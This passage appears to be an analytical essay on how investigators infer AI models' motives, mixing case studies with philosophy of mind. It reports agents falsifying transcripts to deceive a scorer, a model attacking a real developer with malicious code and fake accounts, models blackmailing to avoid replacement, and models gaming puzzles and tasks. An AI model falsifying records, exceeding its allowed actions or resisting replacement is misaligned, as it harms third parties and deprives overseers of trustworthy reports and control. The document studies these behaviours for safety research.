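The agents expected a scorer to judge them by their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain entries that do not match what the agent did. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they accept that they could have missed a more careful forgery.

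The agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Their reasoning is therefore better evidence than their recorded actions in one respect, because they had less reason to write it for the scorer. It also contains many plans to deceive the scorer, which an agent trying to impress it would have left out. Like the minister's damaging diary entry, these passages are strong evidence of the aim they describe.

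They are much weaker evidence that the agents had no wish to deceive people. The investigators searched for signs of such a wish and found only rare, faint ones, but Wijk and colleagues do not rule out that the searches missed stronger examples.

### A limited period and a company's terms

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dates from 7 July or later. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An agent that had learned in training to look for a board and act on what it found there might have behaved in much the same way, whatever it wrote about the scorer.

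OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so readers must rely on paraphrases for the rest. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admit in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

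### An AI reader that believed the agents

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries are too charitable.

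GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not notice it lying about what it read, but they are not confident they would have.

This matters most for the table of motives, which they had no time to check carefully. Suppose an agent joined the attack because others were joining, but wrote that it hoped to learn about the scorer. A credulous reader would list learning about the scorer as the agent's motive. If the reader would do so whether or not that was the real motive, its verdict has a likelihood ratio near 1, which makes it almost no evidence. The order of events is therefore better evidence for the scorer motive than the figure of 97 out of 100.

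### Why did Claude Mythos 5 attack a real developer?

Later in July, UK AISI had an incident in its own tests. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left the model connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

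Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In its first report, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, UK AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that the targets were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. A model on a long task produces more text than it can work with at once, so from time to time it summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

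They then let the model continue the task while another AI system simulated the outside world's responses, so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it went on to prepare or carry out the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in three of 25 runs.

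Mythos 5's answers show that it could recognise the harm when asked, but not that it knew during the attack that it would hurt someone and didn't care. The question drew its attention to harm, which it may not have been considering as it worked. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The experiment is better evidence of what influenced the model's behaviour. An explicit prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, but sixteen statements about who the developer was made no visible difference. If uncertainty about the developer had been the only problem, those statements should have been enough.

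Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked in cases where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### What UK AISI means by motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it wrongly concluded that its approach to the task was safe and acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. They think the underlying motive was probably to complete the task.

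Their main evidence is the model's bad arguments. When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, as a sign that the developer was simulated. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to appear with a real developer as with a simulated one. In 12% of answers it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that June. It also argued that a fair exercise must have a solution, so attacking the developer must be part of it.

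The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model compared, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why it used them.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. The developer was real, so good evidence supported that conclusion and a model could argue for it with less need of bad arguments. A model that had learned to expect simulated targets in security exercises might also misread the evidence in one direction, even if no motive favoured either answer. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the evidence the same and changing which conclusion would help the model finish its task.

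Another result fits motivated reasoning better. In the runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the developer after every turn. As the work went on, it said more and more often that the developer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. But losing track of earlier information during a long task might also explain the result, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is fairly indirect.

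### Anthropic's response

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as UK AISI. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but accepted that the underlying failures might not be limited to cybersecurity.

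In September, Anthropic had reviewed separate incidents in which its models attacked real targets. It identified both "biased reasoning", which led Claude to disregard or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. Correct information should stop a model that has only misread the situation, but it might not stop a reckless one. UK AISI's edited summaries therefore point towards recklessness, unless the model returned to the false belief as it worked.

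Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, so its admission of recklessness deserves more weight than its assurance about its monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in Anthropic's incident with Mythos 5, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model had justified it with invalid reasoning.

Anthropic's newer models behaved better, possibly because they recognised the test. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

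OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code either. But its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those were their real reasons, GPT-5.5 would be more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack once the obstacles were gone.

### Reading an archive and re-running a decision

Wijk and colleagues had to study the Hugging Face attack much as historians study a past event, without rerunning it. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not use, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Even with the model, they could hardly have reproduced several days of messages among 1,200 agents.

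The archive shows how the agents came to share a plan. One asked the others for access to a dataset on Hugging Face, some acted on the request, and hundreds joined after an early success. Restarting a single agent from a summary, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5, would leave out most of this history.

UK AISI could change what the model knew and see whether it acted differently, which reading the logs would not have shown. Its method also relied less on an AI's judgement of motives. Another Claude model, Opus 5, classified the runs, but it is easier to tell whether a run contains an attack than why the model attacked.

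When Mythos 5 carried out the original attack in July, however, its summary described a real person as part of a simulation. For the re-runs, the researchers replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with more neutral ones before adding anything. The false belief that the person was simulated may therefore have mattered more in the original attack than in the re-runs, where the model attacked even when its summary contradicted that belief.

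A similar experiment could test the motive that Wijk and colleagues proposed. Researchers with a suitable model and a secure environment could give new agents the same impossible tasks and truthfully tell some of them that a correct flag is enough to pass. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer only so they could fool it should then submit their flags and stop. Agents that wanted wider access, or were following the others, would still have a reason to attack.

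## Is there always a fact about which reason was the real one?

An investigator may fail to find an agent's real reason because the evidence is too thin, or because there was no single reason to find. To tell which, she can ask whether any further evidence would settle the matter, including evidence that nobody can now get. Suppose Truman told his wife in July 1945 that he preferred not to ask what was in Hiroshima, and neither wrote it down. Historians would have lost the evidence, but there would still be a fact about his motive. But if even a complete record of his words and thoughts would leave two answers equally good, more research can't help.

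### Two reasons, each enough

Suppose a nurse called Ruth turns down a job in another city. The job pays less than her current one, and her father, who lives near her, is ill. Either fact alone would have been enough to make her turn it down.

| Is her father ill? | Does the job pay less? | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuses |
| Yes | No | Refuses |
| No | Yes | Refuses |
| No | No | Accepts |

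She would still have refused the job if her father had been well, because of the pay, and she would still have refused if the pay had been better, because of her father. The usual counterfactual test therefore suggests that neither reason made a difference, although she would have accepted the job if neither had applied.

One way to avoid this result is to start with neither reason and add them one at a time. Whichever comes first changes her answer and gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each reason half. Järviniemi and colleagues used a formula of this kind to divide credit between strategic and non-strategic influences on AI models. Applied to Ruth, it is

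her father's share = (A − B + C) / 2C

where A is 1 if her father's illness alone would make her refuse and 0 if not, B is the same for the pay, and C is the same for both together. Here all three are 1, so his share is ½. But if she would have refused only because of both reasons together, A and B would be 0, and his share would still be ½. The table distinguishes these cases and the shares don't, so an investigator who can fill in the table should report that instead.

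She can also ask how strong each reason was. If Ruth would have refused even double her salary for her father's sake, but would have accepted the lower pay in exchange for a slightly shorter commute, then her father mattered more to her than the pay did. His illness was still no more necessary to this refusal than the lower pay was.

The order of events may matter too. If Ruth read the salary, decided to refuse, and thought of her father only afterwards, then only the pay moved her, and a message she sent between the decision and that thought could prove it. If she had both in mind from the start and gave weight to both, then both moved her. A complete record of her thoughts would show this, and asking which reason was the real one wrongly assumes that there was only one. In American employment law, a court can find that a motive contributed to a decision without finding that it was the only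 one.

AI models can also have several sufficient reasons. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes simulations in which models managing a company's email could blackmail an employee. In one setting, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Anthropic found that a threat to replace or restrict the model could trigger such behaviour on its own, and so could a conflict between the model's goals and the company's. If both are present, removing one may change little. Similarly, in the funding-email experiment, moving the company to Sweden changed little until other objections were gone.

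"Sufficient" here means sufficient given the rest of the situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post accompanying the paper *Model Incrimination*, cites an experiment in which removing one instruction from a blackmail scenario cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

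### Can two interpretations be equally good?

Ruth's case has a clear answer, even if it isn't a single reason. Some philosophers think that other questions about people's minds have no answer. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could mean "part of a rabbit", since the two always appear together. She can ask more questions, but she has to translate those too, and she can make either meaning fit the replies by changing how she translates other words. Quine concluded that two dictionaries could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree, with neither more correct than the other.

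Donald Davidson applied similar reasoning to beliefs and desires. A man who opens an umbrella in the rain may believe that it will keep him dry and want to be dry, or believe that it will soak him and want to be soaked. Interpreters choose the first reading by a principle of charity, assuming that people are mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. They need some such assumption because, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows, the same behaviour can fit opposite desires.

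Davidson accepted that several readings might survive even this. He thought this was as harmless as having two temperature scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. That seems right for many small differences. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who realises at the office that he has left his keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether he believes it is in the bedroom, on the bed or in a coat pocket, but he can still go home and look for it. Having two readings is less harmless if, on one, Ruth stayed because she loved her father and, on the other, because she felt guilty.

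Charity also favours respectable motives. A charitable interpreter would credit the corrupt Chancellor with wanting to reduce obesity, because that is the sensible reason for a tax on sugary drinks. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a "principle of humanity" instead, under which interpreters attribute to people the beliefs and desires they themselves would have had in those people's place, including the mistakes. This allows for greed and error, but it works less well for an agent very unlike the interpreter, as an AI model may be.

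The linguist Noam Chomsky's more basic objection to Quine was that evidence in physics is also compatible with rival theories, yet physicists don't conclude that there is no fact about which is true. Quine replied that even knowing every physical fact would not settle which translation is correct. But his examples mostly concern what speakers say and do, and a fact about their brains might favour one translation over another. So people who ask whether further evidence would settle a motive can reach different answers because they disagree about what could count as evidence.

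### Patterns, inner causes and improvisation

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real patterns in what people do. We take what he called the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If this works better than predicting without it, that is enough, on his view, for the beliefs and desires to count as real. Ruth's concern for her father is real by this test, since it predicts that she will visit him and turn down other distant jobs. If two accounts of her motives made the same predictions in every possible situation, Dennett would see no further fact that could make one right and the other wrong.

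The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that challenges such views. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. It would talk like a thoughtful person, and observers could predict it by treating it as one, but it would not think. Smith and colleagues, who take Dennett's view of AI models, point out that nobody could build it. Storing every possible reply of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

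A more practical objection is that a pattern covers many occasions, and an investigator may want to know about one. From Ruth's visits to her father, the investigator can predict that Ruth would refuse a distant job for his sake, but the visits don't show whether she was thinking of him when she refused this one.

Realists can answer more directly, because they hold that a reason is a cause inside the agent, whether or not anyone can find it. On one version, having a belief means having something like a sentence in the brain that expresses it. If the thought of the salary made Ruth refuse, that was her reason, even if she has forgotten it and left no record.

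But some patterns have no single inner cause. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program need not represent them, because each one may result from a new search. A person's ambition could also be a real tendency that shows in many decisions without being one thing in the brain. A realist would then have to deny that ambition was ever her reason, or accept that some reasons are not separate inner causes.

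The British behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of motives and that the brain improvises them as needed. If Anna Karenina had survived her fall under the train and been asked why she jumped, he suggests, she would have had to interpret her own behaviour, much as Tolstoy's readers do. This is more radical than saying that people confabulate, or are wrong about their reasons, because it implies that there may have been no earlier reason to be wrong about.

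In choice blindness studies, people readily explained choices they had never made, which supports Chater. The best evidence against him comes from experiments by Morris and colleagues on rental homes, where people described what had guided their choices better than observers who had seen every choice. Chater can reply that people improvise from memories of what they did before, but then the observers should have done about as well. His view is more plausible for an unusual decision, such as Anna's, than for preferences someone has applied many times. Even in an unusual decision, what a person was thinking as she acted may have led her to act, although the thought had not existed a minute earlier.

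### Does a model have one view of what it is doing?

Researchers who investigate AI models' motives mostly avoid this dispute by adopting a working definition. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a motivation as any factor that is easy to state and helps to explain what a model does in many different contexts, which is close to Dennett's view. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, often cheated at puzzles, and instructions rarely stopped it, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. "It wants to win at any cost" is therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour, because a model with that motivation would have kept cheating against a human.

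The definition also helps when a single run is too ambiguous to settle. Models sometimes make failed work look successful, and there may be no fact about whether a particular case is dishonesty or incompetence. But if a model does this more often when nobody is checking, incompetence alone explains the pattern poorly. That conclusion is about the model's tendency, and any given run may remain unexplained.

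The post also reports a worry, credited mainly to the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, that a model may be "split-brained". It might hold a belief while producing one word but not while producing another, or one part of it might drive an action while another part registers that the action is wrong. The post calls a bad action misaligned if the model took it knowing that it violated the user's intent. If the model is divided, there may be no single answer to whether it knew.

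Kimi K2 Thinking may have been in a mild version of this state. It had to write instructions that would help an older model solve maths problems in general, but it often included the answers to the practice problems. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. So it could recognise the problem, but apparently didn't consider it until it had to. People are divided in similar ways. Someone who eats the cake she has just decided not to eat still has a reason for eating it.

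Some evidence also suggests that models' behaviour and self-descriptions change together. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* describes an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them behave badly more generally, and then trained them back. At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models' answers were, how much harmful intent they stated, and how harmful they rated themselves. The three measures rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. This counts against a complete split between behaviour and self-description, but the models may just have learned a harmful character along with its self-description. Averages over many answers also can't show whether a model was divided while giving a particular answer.

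### Who can label a model's intent?

Several research groups are trying to build deception detectors, which would reveal when a model is trying to mislead someone, for instance from its internal activity. To test a detector, they need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has suitable examples.

A false statement alone doesn't show that an agent intends to deceive. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out and play. It may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Seeing how the dog behaves when its owner obviously doesn't believe it would help to distinguish the two, and researchers can vary a model's situation in the same way.

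Models also play roles. In one test, a prompt casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that the documents were safe, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as a novelist would describe a character. Novelists aren't lying when they write a liar's lines, and Gemini may not have been lying either. In other cases, an instruction may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to make it say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

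An agent's reasons are hard to identify because an observer usually needs to know two of three things (its beliefs, its desires and its actions) to work out the third. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food and safety, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation its only actions are more words. If it contradicts itself, an observer can't easily tell which statement it believes.

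Researchers can try to create labelled cases by training models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The labels reliably record what the researchers trained into each model, but they don't show whether a model hides its loyalty to mislead people or denies it by reflex.

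*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests constructing pairs of cases that look the same but have different causes. In one, a model is asked to repay a friend but has secret instructions to send the money to an account whose name differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the model has only the honest task, and the researchers afterwards change the friend's name to the misspelt version throughout the record. Both records show a payment to the same account, but only one model meant to send money to the wrong person. Telling the two cases apart is a real test of an investigator, but the dishonest model was following instructions, so success wouldn't prove that the investigator could recognise a goal that a model had formed for itself.

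Smith and colleagues don't think the task is impossible. Biologists have identified strategic deception in some primates and crows, and AI agents that act as well as produce text give observers more chances to see a model's actions contradict its statements.

### What apes can teach about AI scheming

In the late 1960s a chimpanzee called Washoe, whose trainers had taught her sign language, saw a swan and signed "water bird". Many people thought she had invented a name for it, though she may only have been naming the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded sessions with his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

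In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see the same mistakes in research on whether AI models scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that keeps out bots, and claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack control conditions. For example, if a model wavers between completing its task and obeying an order to shut down, researchers should check whether it wavers as much between two instructions about which dessert to recommend.

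A single well-documented case can disprove the claim that a model never does something, but it is much weaker evidence of why the model did it. Summerfield and colleagues use the analogy of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One call can't show whether she is cheating or mistaken, but a season in which her errors nearly always favour her would be strong evidence of cheating.

They also object to describing models in terms of beliefs and desires, because a model can play many characters. An actor who plays a gangster doesn't thereby want to hurt anyone, and similarly we shouldn't attribute a character's motives to everything the model might do. But the gangster in the play does have motives, and they help the audience predict what he will do next. Most users meet only one of a model's characters, the helpful assistant, so that character's motives are worth knowing even if the model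 could play others.

Järviniemi and colleagues designed their study of 23 models partly to meet such criticisms, with controlled changes and a plan registered in advance. They concede that they did not test any explicit account of what the models believed or wanted. In a summary of the work, UK AISI asks why a model might delete a message more often when its goals conflict with people's. It may be pursuing its goals, or the conflict may only make the chance to delete the message more noticeable. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by making that chance equally obvious with and without the conflict, and checking whether the conflict still made a difference.
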